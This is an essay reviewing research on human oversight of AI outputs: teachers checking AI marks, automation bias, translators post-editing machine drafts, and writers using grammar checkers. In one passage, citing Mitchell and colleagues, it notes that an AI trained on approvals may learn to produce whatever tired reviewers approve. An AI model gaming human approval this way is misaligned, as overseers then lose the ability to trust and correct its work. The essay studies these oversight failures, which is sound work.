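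Experts who try such supervision often redo the original task themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's.

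They soon found this unworkable. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Participants said they felt bored, tired, frustrated, stressed and useless. Some were more positive, and one who looked for students the AI might wrongly fail found the work meaningful.

After the first attempt, the markers preferred to check only a selection of the marks. Some looked at full marks or zeros, some at students close to failing, and some at whatever was easiest or most enjoyable. Each choice misses different errors. Someone who checks only full marks can only lower them, and someone who checks only failing students will mostly raise marks. Neither is likely to notice if the AI marks a group of students in the middle of the range slightly too harshly.

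The participants then designed their own checking screens. They wanted a clear description of their role, more insight into how the AI had reached its marks, a way to contribute something useful, and contact with other people. One wanted to see how confident the AI was, to start "where they need me most". Others added encouraging comments for students, or a shared "Board of Shame" for odd answers.

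Two of the four groups left out a button to accept or reject each mark, because it would draw people back into marking everything, and provided a single button to finish the whole task. Most marks would then take effect without anyone deciding on them individually, which gives up step-by-step control to make the job bearable. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong marks each approach caught, and their participants were new to AI marking. The workshops show what may motivate reviewers, but not whether more enjoyable checking is more accurate.

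### Blame, time pressure and fear of replacement

The same job can cause anxiety as well as boredom. One group of markers in the workshops felt responsible to the students for any mistakes, and one of its members felt guilty about lowering marks that would have stood if the marker had done nothing. A participant in another group felt safer because they could share responsibility with the AI.

Reviewers have some reason to worry about blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator may take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the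 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

A marker who signs off an answer every 15 seconds could end up in the same position. Even if the marker is not morally responsible by Sterz and colleagues' account, an employer or an angry parent may blame the person whose name is on the form.

What a frightened reviewer does depends on which mistake they expect to suffer for. Suppose a missed error would cost the reviewer *M* in blame, and a needless correction would cost them *F* in lost time or complaints. If an output has probability *p* of being wrong, correcting it is the safer choice for the reviewer when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

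p > F / (F + M).

If missing an error is nine times as bad as making a needless correction, the reviewer should change anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, even though most of these changes may be needless. If a strict daily quota makes a needless correction four times as bad as a missed error, the reviewer should approve anything less than 80% likely to be wrong. Equally skilled reviewers therefore correct too much when they are anxious about missing errors and approve quickly when they are anxious about the quota. Time pressure also makes it harder to judge how likely an error is.

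Fear of replacement could also lead reviewers to correct too much or too little. A reviewer may correct harmless wording to prove that the job is still necessary, or approve quickly to keep up with the machine. Someone who suspects that their corrections will train their replacement may make fewer of them. Translators voice such worries, but researchers have rarely measured both the anxiety of people who check AI outputs and the number of errors they catch. The formula describes how fear could change decisions, but not how often it does.

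Having to answer for one's decisions can also improve them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed its wrong advice less often.

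In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

These findings are compatible with Elish's argument. Participants in the flight task had other instruments that showed when the aid was wrong, so they could avoid blame by checking them. Elish's operators had much less chance of preventing what went wrong. Accountability gives reviewers a reason to check, which helps if they have time and checking can reveal the error. Otherwise, it mainly adds fear. A company that holds reviewers accountable for speed gives them a reason to check less.

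### Whether oversight itself wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues take the argument about lost practice furthest, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that checking an AI agent requires expertise, critical thinking and awareness of what the agent is doing, and that extended use of AI weakens all three, so people become worse overseers the longer they do the job. The AI may get worse too. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system can learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.

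Much of their evidence comes from people who used AI without overseeing it in this sense. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study, and an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They also cite research in which chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu is closer to their subject because it looked at programmers who supervise coding agents. These programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests.

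| Evidence | What people were doing | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Polish colonoscopies | Their usual work, with AI on some days | Possibly weaker performance without AI |
| Essay writers' brain activity | Writing with a chatbot | A difference during the task |
| Dhanorkar's programmers | Supervising AI agents | Shortcuts in checking |
| Cummings's vehicle operators | Monitoring automation | Distraction within four hours |
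| Endsley and Kiris's navigators | Working at different levels of control | Poorer awareness and slower recovery |

The last three rows concern oversight, but none shows the same people losing ability over months of doing it. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts, including one from a developer who finds checking coding agents "stultifying". Such accounts are good evidence that the work can be dull, but weaker evidence that it does lasting damage.

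The studies of AI use are still relevant, because a person who approves an agent's work has also stopped doing that work. If doctors can lose skill while still performing a procedure, someone who only approves the result has even less chance to practise. But the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after using AI, and the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden defects later in the session, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Oversight with feedback may teach people something. The claim that oversight erodes their skills is a reasonable hypothesis. A fair test would compare people who approve finished outputs with people who do the same task with AI help, by testing both groups on unaided work several months later.

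Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in a long sequence that is hard to follow. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since people seldom read them closely and can anchor on them. They therefore want organisations to add measures such as rotation, breaks and regular practice without AI. Even without proof that oversight causes harm, the later generation of operators Bainbridge describes, who start work after the automation arrives, would need regular practice because they never learned to do the job by hand.

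## Machine translation: control and effort in correcting a draft

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Translators who do it still practise part of their usual job, because they read the original and write some of the final wording themselves. Researchers have timed post-editing, counted the edits and tracked translators' eye movements, so the effort involved is better documented than it is for most other kinds of step-by-step control.

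### Correcting one sentence

Translation software divides a text into segments, usually single sentences, and shows each one next to the machine's draft. In an example from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), the English segment is a question about why people "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps". The Italian draft translates "jump through extra hoops" as *devono fare un salto in più*, which means "have to make one more jump".

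The translator reads the English and recognises the hoops as a figure of speech for needless trouble. The Italian is grammatical but odd, because it describes people literally jumping to install an app. The draft also has a less obvious fault, which the translator finds by comparing it with the English. It adds *devono* ("have to"), although the English doesn't say that anyone is forced to do anything. After accepting or correcting the draft, the translator moves on to the next segment.

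Sarti and colleagues print four professionals' corrections of this draft. One changed a single word, replacing the jump with a step (*passaggio*), and kept *devono*. Two others also wrote about extra steps but removed *devono*. The fourth used an Italian idiom, *fanno i salti mortali* (literally "do somersaults"), which is closer in tone to the English. The one-word correction reads well but keeps an obligation that the machine translation added, as can happen when a draft anchors the person correcting it.

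How much a post-editor should change depends on the job. *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing* (Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund, 2024) describes two standards used in the industry. Light post-editing requires only the changes that make a text understandable, even if mistakes of style and grammar remain. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation. The "extra step" would pass as light post-editing, but a client who had paid for full post-editing might expect the idiom. Accepting such a sentence can be judged a miss only once the client has chosen a standard.

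Interactive tools instead propose the next words as the translator types. Suppose the translator begins the same sentence with *Perché la gente si complica* ("Why do people complicate"). The tool might offer *la vita* ("their lives"), which the translator can accept with one key. If the translator types something else, the tool proposes a new ending to fit. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues trace this approach to Martin Kay, who in 1980 proposed a cooperative system as an alternative to replacing translators.

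Translators make the final decision on every sentence in both post-editing and interactive translation, but in post-editing they start from the machine's draft. With an interactive tool, they can start the sentence themselves, and the machine's suggestions have to follow from what they have written. This advantage is smaller if the tool displays a complete sentence before they type anything. Translators using an interactive tool also have to make a decision every few words, rather than judge a finished sentence once.

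### Time, keystrokes and thought

In 2001 the translation scholar Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort in post-editing. Temporal effort is the time it takes, technical effort is the typing and deleting, and cognitive effort is the thinking. Software can log time and keystrokes, but researchers have to infer cognitive effort.

The usual measure of technical effort is an edit rate called HTER, which is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected sentence. In the Google Maps example, the translator who changed one word made one edit in a 14-word sentence, a rate of 7%. The translator who used the somersault idiom made six edits in a 12-word sentence, a rate of 50%.

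These edit rates measure how far the draft was from the version the translator chose, not how hard the translator thought. The first translator may have spent a minute looking for an idiom before settling for "step", and the second may have known the idiom at once. A translator who spends five minutes confirming that a medical term is correct, and then accepts the draft unchanged, has an edit rate of zero.

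Eye trackers come closer to measuring thought, assuming that people think about what they are looking at. Rojo López and colleagues analysed recordings of 18 professional translators and 20 students correcting a Spanish draft of a 191-word newspaper article. Some corrected a draft from a modern neural system and others one from an older statistical system. Neither the time taken nor the length of each look differed significantly between professionals and students or between the two systems, although looks were somewhat shorter with the neural draft. With so few people and one short text, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

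Rojo López and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Antonio Toral and others in which translators' pauses were, if anything, longer with neural drafts than with statistical ones. Better drafts need fewer edits but not necessarily less thought, because a translator can easily see that a garbled sentence is wrong but has to compare a fluent one with the original before trusting it.

### The cost of feminine forms

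If a translation tool makes eight in ten job titles masculine, a translator can still produce a fair text by correcting the draft, but the corrections take work. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this work. They gave Google Translate drafts from English into Italian, Spanish or German to 88 people: 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students.

The researchers used sets of 250 sentences, each mentioning at least one person, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". For each draft, one participant corrected it to refer to a woman and a different participant corrected it to refer to a man. Each participant corrected equal numbers of sentences to the feminine and the masculine. The researchers told participants which gender was right and asked for light post-editing.

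| Sentences and editors | Time for feminine | Time for masculine | Sentences changed for feminine | Sentences changed for masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speakers talking about themselves | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unclear | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unclear | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
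| German, gender unclear | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unclear, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

The feminine versions took longer in every set. The gap was smallest where the English contained a clue such as "she", which suggests that the software used such clues but did not always get the gender right. On average, feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The average edit rate was about 3.2 times as high for feminine versions (12.7%) as for masculine ones (4.0%), although the paper's summary of its findings gives "four times".

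The difference in time is probably smaller than in the recorded times. The software counted no time for sentences that participants left unchanged, although they had to read those too. If reading and approving an unchanged sentence took ten seconds, the totals would be about 152 minutes for the feminine versions and 99 for the masculine ones. The feminine versions would then take about one and a half times as long, instead of more than twice as long.

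The gaps in time and in edits correlated only moderately across sentences (0.54), which fits with their measuring different kinds of effort. Both correlated weakly (about −0.2) with the automatic scores that developers use to measure gender bias. A small bias on such a score therefore does not mean that users will have little to correct.

Savoldi and colleagues calculated the price of an average Italian set of 5,629 words under two common payment schemes. With a flat rate per word, the client pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator isn't paid for the extra editing the feminine version needs. With a rate that rises with the number of edits, the masculine version still costs €177.30 but the feminine one costs €202.63, so a woman who wants her biography translated pays 14% more than a man.

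Even the rate based on edits leaves translators unpaid for much of the extra time that feminine versions take. For the professionals working into Italian, these versions took 78% more recorded time on average, but the price rose by only 14%. The flat rate works out at about €116 per recorded hour for masculine versions and €65 for feminine ones, and the rate based on edits raises the feminine figure only to about €75. The true hourly figures would be lower and closer together, because the recorded time leaves out the unchanged sentences.

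Human control can thus correct an unfair output while the burden of correcting it still falls unfairly. The translated biography describes a woman correctly, but she or her translator has borne the extra work or expense. Savoldi and colleagues add that underpaid translators may make fewer corrections than the text needs, though they didn't test this. Their experiment also can't show how often translators overlook a wrong gender, because participants knew what to look for. The students concentrated almost entirely on gendered words and did little to improve the rest of the translation.

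### Highlighting likely errors

Software that highlights likely errors might reduce the work of finding them. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 24 professional translators, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Another 18 professionals helped prepare the highlights and judge the results. The researchers chose medical abstracts and social media posts because these are hard to translate by machine.

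Each translator used one of four versions of the screen, and three people used each version in each language. The first version had no highlights. The second highlighted words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, to approximate a very good error detector. The third highlighted words flagged by XCOMET, a program trained on errors that people had labelled. The fourth highlighted words for which the translation model's probabilities varied most when the researchers ran it repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random.

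None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator. The researchers also compared each translator's speed with their speed on a later task without highlights, though this comparison is rough because the later task used different texts. About two-thirds of those who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, in some cases taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

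Highlights also affected how much people edited. Translators into Italian changed more of the text with highlights (12% to 16%) than without them (about 5%), while translators into Dutch changed less (9% to 11%, compared with 14%). The researchers think cultural differences may be involved, but with only three people in each group, personal habits could also have played a part. Sentences with more highlighting took longer to edit, which may reflect extra mental effort, although nobody measured that directly.

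Other translators then marked the errors in 148 of the segments, before and after correction. The table shows the total of minor and major errors, averaged over the three translators in each group.

| Version | Errors in Italian | Errors in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 150 | 134 |
| Corrected without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Corrected with earlier translators' changes highlighted | 44 | 120 |
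| Corrected with XCOMET's highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Corrected with uncertain words highlighted | 119 | 84 |

Without highlights, professional translators reduced errors by about a third in Italian and a quarter in Dutch. Many of the remaining errors were matters of style, on which translators can reasonably disagree. But even though the translators had complete control over every sentence, errors of accuracy, such as mistranslations and omissions, fell only from 57 to 29 in Italian and from 72 to 51 in Dutch.

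The effect of highlights on quality was inconsistent. Highlighting the earlier translators' changes was the most helpful method in Italian but was worse than no highlights in Dutch. The Dutch translations corrected with XCOMET's highlights had as many errors as the machine drafts. The accuracy of the highlights alone does not easily explain these differences, which are more likely with small groups.

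A test with planted errors gave a clearer result. The researchers put 13 serious errors into the drafts, such as a reversed negation or an altered number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them, a difference of at most two or three errors per person. Yet one translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so people may be poor judges of whether an aid has helped them.

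The drafts came from NLLB, an openly available translation model that is older than current large language models. A better model would leave fewer errors, but the experiment doesn't show what share of those translators would catch.

### Sharing a translation one cannot read

Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of the people who use machine translation are not professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 public-service workers in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. A nurse who uses machine translation to write instructions for a patient can decide whether to hand them over, but may have no way to tell whether the translation is right.

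Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to imagine they had a neighbour who spoke only Spanish during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. Bilingual judges had already classed half of the translations as safe and half as needing review.

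In one example, the English text said that most cases in children were "mild or moderate" and that a significant fraction got pneumonia. The translation said that most cases were mild to critical and that the pneumonia was severe, which might needlessly frighten a parent.

The 72 participants in the analysis were right about 73.3% of the safe translations but only 50.9% of the unsafe ones, so they held back about a quarter of the safe translations and half of the unsafe ones. People who guessed would hold back both kinds equally often. The participants did a little better than that, perhaps because words like *críticos* resemble English.

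Participants then saw each translation again with one of four aids: XCOMET's error highlights, a short explanation by a language model, a back-translation (the Spanish translated back into English by machine), or a table of questions about the sentence. The table showed answers drawn from the original English and from the back-translation, and coloured them differently if they did not match. For the example above, the table included a question about what type of cases children had.

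| Aid | Unsafe translations stopped | Safe translations held back | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Error highlights | 55% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Language model's explanation | 68% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Back-translation | 62% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Question table | 69% | 15% | 1.5 |

The sensitivity figures are calculated from the published percentages. The explanation helped people stop more bad translations, but partly by making them more suspicious of good ones too. The question table helped people stop more bad translations and accept more good ones. Accuracy did not improve in a separate group that saw each translation twice without any aid, so the gains did not come from a second look.

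Error highlights helped least, because they marked words the participants could not read. One person complained that knowing a word was wrong was pointless without knowing what it meant. The aids that worked best put the evidence into English and let people compare it with the original. Explanations were more likely to mislead people. Participants abandoned a correct decision in 13.3% of cases after reading an explanation, compared with 7% to 8% for the back-translation and the question table.

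The researchers chose aids that pointed to the right decision only about half the time, so people who always followed them would have done no better than chance. Better aids should produce better decisions. The errors were also artificial, and all the sentences concerned one topic. People with the most useful aid still approved 31% of the unsafe translations. Participants rated the explanation, the back-translation and the question table as equally helpful, so asking users which aid they liked would not have identified the best one.

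A related problem affects people who read only the translation. Carpuat and colleagues report that clumsy wording reduces trust more than a wrong meaning does, although a wrong meaning can be more misleading. A reader may therefore reject an awkward but correct translation and accept a smooth but false one. Ki and colleagues' participants had the same formal power as a professional translator to withhold a sentence, but they lacked the knowledge to use it well, which an approval button does not provide.

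### Tired translators and unwilling ones

A translator who slows down or lets errors through may be exhausted, or may have lost interest in the job. A break should help an exhausted translator, but not one who resents the work or the pay. *Differentiated Measurements for Fatigue and Demotivation in Translation Process* (Mao, 2022) proposes ways to tell the two apart.

Mao's most practical suggestion is to look at when the problem begins. Other suggestions need sensors. Fatigue develops after long work, and one study of computer users found signs of it after 30 to 40 minutes. But someone correcting a draft can lack motivation from the first sentence.

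| Sign | Fatigue | Lost motivation |
|---|---|---|
| When it begins | After prolonged work | At any time, including the start |
| Muscles | Measurable tiring in the hands or around the eyes | No such tiring |
| Brain activity | Signs of drowsiness | No particular drowsiness |
| Arousal of the nervous system | Higher in some studies | Lower, with a fall in blood pressure |

Mao proposes these measures based on research on other tasks, especially driving, but does not test whether they can distinguish tiredness from motivation in translators. The closest support is a 2015 study of working memory by Gergelyfi and others. In that study, people who felt more tired blinked more, but bodily responses to a reward did not vary with tiredness.

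Mao warns that pupil size is an ambiguous sign of fatigue because light, coffee, time pressure and the emotional content of a text also affect it. Work quality is also an unreliable sign, because tired people can maintain it for a while by trying harder. An employer would do better to combine a questionnaire with a record of when errors occur than to rely on a single sensor.

Translators' accounts suggest several reasons why motivation might suffer. *Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy* (Jiménez Crespo, 2024) surveyed 41 translators in the United States in May 2024. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their control over the technology they used at 76 on average, and their ability to turn tools on and off at 81. When they imagined working on a platform with AI built in, the average fell to 47.

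The translators mostly expected to lose control to other people, such as clients, agencies and technology companies, and less often to the software. More experienced translators felt less pressure to use particular tools and expected to keep more control in future. None said anyone had forced them to use a large language model. The survey was small and relied on volunteers, most of them freelancers, so the averages may not represent the profession. Conditions may also have changed since 2024.

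Open-ended answers from the same project show what the translators meant by control. Jiménez-Crespo (2025), in *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, analysed responses from 50 people. When asked what they might lose as AI spread, they most often mentioned having to post-edit, losing creativity and no longer producing the first version. One expected to lose "the actual conversion of one language to another". Another feared that AI suggestions would block their creativity.

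These translators wanted more than a right of approval. One wanted a box to tick before any translation counted as approved by a human, which is the simplest form of step-by-step control. But another said, "autonomy is me creating the translation", and welcomed AI only as a source of suggestions. A post-editor makes the final decision on every sentence but may still feel that someone else has taken over the interesting part of the work. An interactive tool, or a button that hides the draft until the translator asks for it, would address this complaint better than another approval step.

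The translators also worried about money. One expected to lose the power to negotiate rates, the chance to translate from scratch and the quality of the result. Another did not want to learn new software unless the client paid for the time. Jiménez Crespo cites a 2024 survey by María Isabel Rivas Ginel and others. Of the roughly 600 language professionals surveyed, 62% saw generative AI as a threat to the profession and 49% said AI tools increased their mental effort. Neither figure measures anxiety during post-editing or its effect on the errors translators catch.

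*Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals* (Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez, 2025) examined whether translators' worries were about AI itself. It concluded that most were about post-editing, quality, creativity and control over the final product, which were familiar issues before large language models arrived. Its data also came from open answers in a larger survey on control and autonomy, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation. The paper attributes the result partly to how few translators were using AI in their regular work at the time. Some already used it for related tasks without post-editing its translations.

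Agencies sometimes send out files in which certain segments are already filled in and locked. Some of the complaints from Jiménez-Crespo's respondents were about these segments, which they wanted the power to override. A translator who finds "he" where a locked segment should say "she" knows what is wrong but cannot change it, and so has the opposite problem from the people who could not read Spanish.

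## Grammar and spelling tools: many small decisions to accept or reject

People who write with a grammar checker can change any word on the page, unlike translators working with locked segments. Their decisions are also smaller than a post-editor's, because they may be judging a single comma or verb ending instead of a whole sentence. But a page can contain twenty such decisions, and they often come up while the writer is still working out what to say.

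### Correct flags, false flags and missing flags

Jisc's *From typos to tone* (2025), a test of current writing tools, includes "effected" in place of "affected" among its sample errors. If a tool suggests "affected" and the writer accepts, the text improves. But checking the suggestion requires knowing the difference between the two verbs, and the writers who most need the correction are the least likely to know it.

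A tool can also flag a phrase that is correct. In an example from a 2005 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, a writer types "Multiple regression was run". Multiple regression is a statistical method, but Microsoft Word underlines "regression" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, the verb no longer agrees, so Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". If the writer accepts that too, the sentence becomes "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but means that someone ran several analyses instead of one.

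The second suggestion was right once the writer had accepted the first. Someone judging it on its own would have no reason to reject it, and no underlining remains to show that the meaning has changed.

Third, the tool may leave an error unmarked. In another of the experiment's examples, Word did not mark "role-out" in "Go ahead with the complete role-out". The writer has no suggestion to accept or reject, so the mistake stays unless they notice it themselves. For unmarked text, a grammar checker therefore works like exception review. A writer who has dealt with every underline may feel that they have checked the whole letter when they have checked only the parts the tool flagged.

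People may also disagree about which flags are false. Jisc points out that correct grammar depends more on context and intent than correct spelling does, and that even experts don't always agree.

### Strong and weak writers with the same software

Galletta and colleagues tested all three situations with 65 students, who edited a business letter in Word 2003. The checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct phrases that Word also flagged, and five errors that Word missed. They divided the students into two groups at the median of their standardised verbal test scores and counted the errors remaining in the edited letters.

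| Places in the letter | Higher verbal scores, with the checker on | Lower verbal scores, with the checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Left fewer errors | Left far fewer, and caught up with the stronger group |
| Correct phrases that Word flagged | Made more wrong changes | Made more wrong changes |
| Errors that Word missed | Left about twice as many | Also did worse, but lost less |

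Early press reports combined these results into a single count. They said that, among 33 students, those with high verbal scores averaged about 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with low scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The published sample was larger and included 33 undergraduates, so the reports may describe only the first part of the study. Their totals also can't come from the published scoring, which allowed at most 15 errors per letter.

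The single count also doesn't show that the stronger writers were better than the others at finding unmarked errors only when the checker was off. Both groups handled the correct phrases worse with the checker on, and there was little difference between the groups with or without it.

The researchers chose equal numbers of the three kinds of test item, so Word was wrong in two places out of three. In a letter with many ordinary typing errors, the help with flagged errors could easily outweigh the harm, so these results don't mean that people should turn the checker off.

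Galletta and colleagues thought that the stronger writers relied on the software and stopped looking. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, suggest another explanation. A good speller may hesitate over a difficult word, see no underline and conclude that the word is right. A poor speller would not have hesitated, so the missing underline does them no harm. A reminder to read carefully might help writers who have stopped looking, but those who treat a missing underline as evidence need to know which kinds of error the tool tends to miss.

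Word 2003's error rates are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because people using newer tools also have to deal with false flags and missed errors. *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* reports that a spell checker reduced everyone's spelling errors, but not errors with homophones, words that sound alike, such as "witch" and "which". Poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when they used it. A modern tool that catches most homophone errors gives people even more reason to relax, and the few errors it misses may be harder to find because they are rare.

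### Choosing how much to flag

A checker can flag every doubtful word or only those that are very likely to be wrong. Gadala and colleagues compared two such settings with 47 people, who each edited four passages of about 650 words. A simulated spell checker highlighted words in red without suggesting corrections, so the researchers controlled exactly which ones it marked. This is what it did with an easy passage containing 13 misspellings:

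| Setting | Misspellings flagged | Misspellings missed | Correct words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 |
| Cautious | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The simulated checker made nine mistakes in either setting, but the mix of misses and false alarms differed. This made little difference to the average number of errors left in the finished text. In easy passages, people left an average of 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the cautious one. In difficult passages, they left 11.6 and 12.0.

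The averages don't show how results varied with the editors' skill. In easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the cautious one. In difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

The evidence for these differences is mixed. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the best setting depended on ability, and only one was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The idea that ability and difficulty matter in combination has more support, since three of four tests were significant. But a rule such as "sensitive for experts, cautious for beginners" would go beyond the data.

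Skill again did little to stop people from spoiling correct text. The researchers also gave everyone a dictation test to measure spelling. The better spellers left an average of 23 of the 60 misspellings in the four passages uncorrected, and the others left 36. But the two groups wrongly changed almost the same number of correct words (7.3 and 7.6).

Letting people choose their own setting may not help. Of the 35 participants who preferred one setting, about as many chose the one that suited them worse as chose the better one.

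### Trusting a tool too much and too little

People adjust to a tool's reliability to some extent. In *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), participants made judgements about language with help from a fictional text-editing aid. Some had a more reliable aid than others, and this affected how readily they accepted its advice, as did the trust in similar systems they had reported beforehand. Their belief in their own ability (self-efficacy) had no detectable effect.

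Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken. Those with a more reliable aid were also more confident when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it. But participants overestimated their performance overall.

*Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a 2022 doctoral thesis, reports five related experiments on spelling and grammar checking. People could tell how well an aid was doing without feedback on its performance, but they still underused a highly reliable one. Trust in similar systems mattered less than predicted.

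This underuse is consistent with Galletta and colleagues' finding that students accepted too many wrong suggestions, because the same person can make both mistakes. Suppose 90 of a tool's 100 suggestions are right, and a writer who can't tell which ones are wrong accepts 80 at random. On average, the writer accepts 8 wrong suggestions and rejects 18 right ones, which makes 26 mistakes. Accepting everything would reduce the total to 10 but let in two more wrong suggestions. A writer can avoid both mistakes only by learning to recognise the wrong suggestions.

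### Second-language writers, names and dialects

People writing in a second language have more to gain from a checker, but they also have more flags to judge. In *Automated written corrective feedback*, Ranalli and Yamashita (2022) ran Grammarly and Word's checker on 68 essays by international students entering a US university.

| Measure | Grammarly | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 1,412 | 780 |
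| Flags that marked a real error | 88% | 92% |
| Spelling errors found | 86% | 74% |
| Subject-verb agreement errors found | 67% | 35% |
| Errors with "a", "an" and "the" found | 47% | Very few |
| Preposition errors found | 33% | Very few |

Grammarly produced about 21 flags per essay of just under 300 words. Two or three of those flags were false, and it missed about six article or preposition errors. A student could respond correctly to every flag and still hand in an essay with those six errors.

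One student wrote that "these situations happen because adolescent failed to recognize" the difference between video games and real life. Grammarly suggested "the adolescent", but the context called for the plural, "adolescents". As with "multiple regressions", the suggestion fixes the grammar but changes the meaning. A student who is unsure when English requires "the" will find it hard to reject this suggestion. Grammarly has changed since these tests, so its current error rates are probably different.

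Checkers can also flag correctly spelled names. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) counted grammatical errors in essays with LanguageTool, an open-source checker, but had to turn off its spelling rules because it treated Indian proper nouns as mistakes. Writers whose names the software recognises never have to decide whether to ignore the line under their own name or add it to a dictionary, as other writers do.

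Dialects are harder to handle, because a form may be correct in one variety of English and wrong in another. In African American English, "She be working" means she works regularly, while "She is working" refers to the present moment. A checker that recognises only standard English would suggest replacing "be" with "is", and accepting the suggestion would change the meaning. The writer might want the standard form in a job application but not in a story's dialogue.

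A rule that "they" is always plural would have a similar effect on "Alex said they would be late". A writer who accepted "he" as a replacement would be using the wrong pronoun if Alex uses "they". In both cases, the writer can reject the suggestion, but may have to do so every time the form appears. These examples show how a checker could treat some writers unfairly, but not how often current products do.

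AI writing tools may also be able to reduce stereotypes in hiring memos and performance reviews, but wording that removes one stereotype about a woman can expose her to another among readers. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked?* describes research in which people were less likely to say they would enjoy working with a woman, and links this to a known backlash against women who seem autonomous or assertive.

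### Interruptions and relief

A correct flag can still appear at a bad time. In a second experiment, Ranalli and Yamashita recorded 20 students as they wrote one essay with Word and one with Grammarly. With Word's default settings, which checked only spelling and formatting such as spaces, 89% of flags appeared where the student was typing. With Grammarly, 79% appeared in earlier text, and the average delay was 17.5 seconds.

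The students typed in bursts of 11.6 seconds on average before pausing for at least two seconds. By the time Grammarly marked an error, they had usually moved on to another phrase. A writer who turns back to fix the error may lose the sentence they were holding in mind. Ranalli and Yamashita cite a 2010 experiment by Van Waes and others in which people could either finish a sentence or first correct an error in its opening words. They finished the sentence first in about 90% of cases.

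Ranalli and Yamashita measured the delay but didn't ask whether it distracted the students, who may have ignored the flags until they were ready. A short delay may even suit someone practising a language, because corrections work best within about 40 seconds according to one theory of learning. For more demanding writing, the researchers suggest running the checker at suitable points instead of leaving it on throughout.

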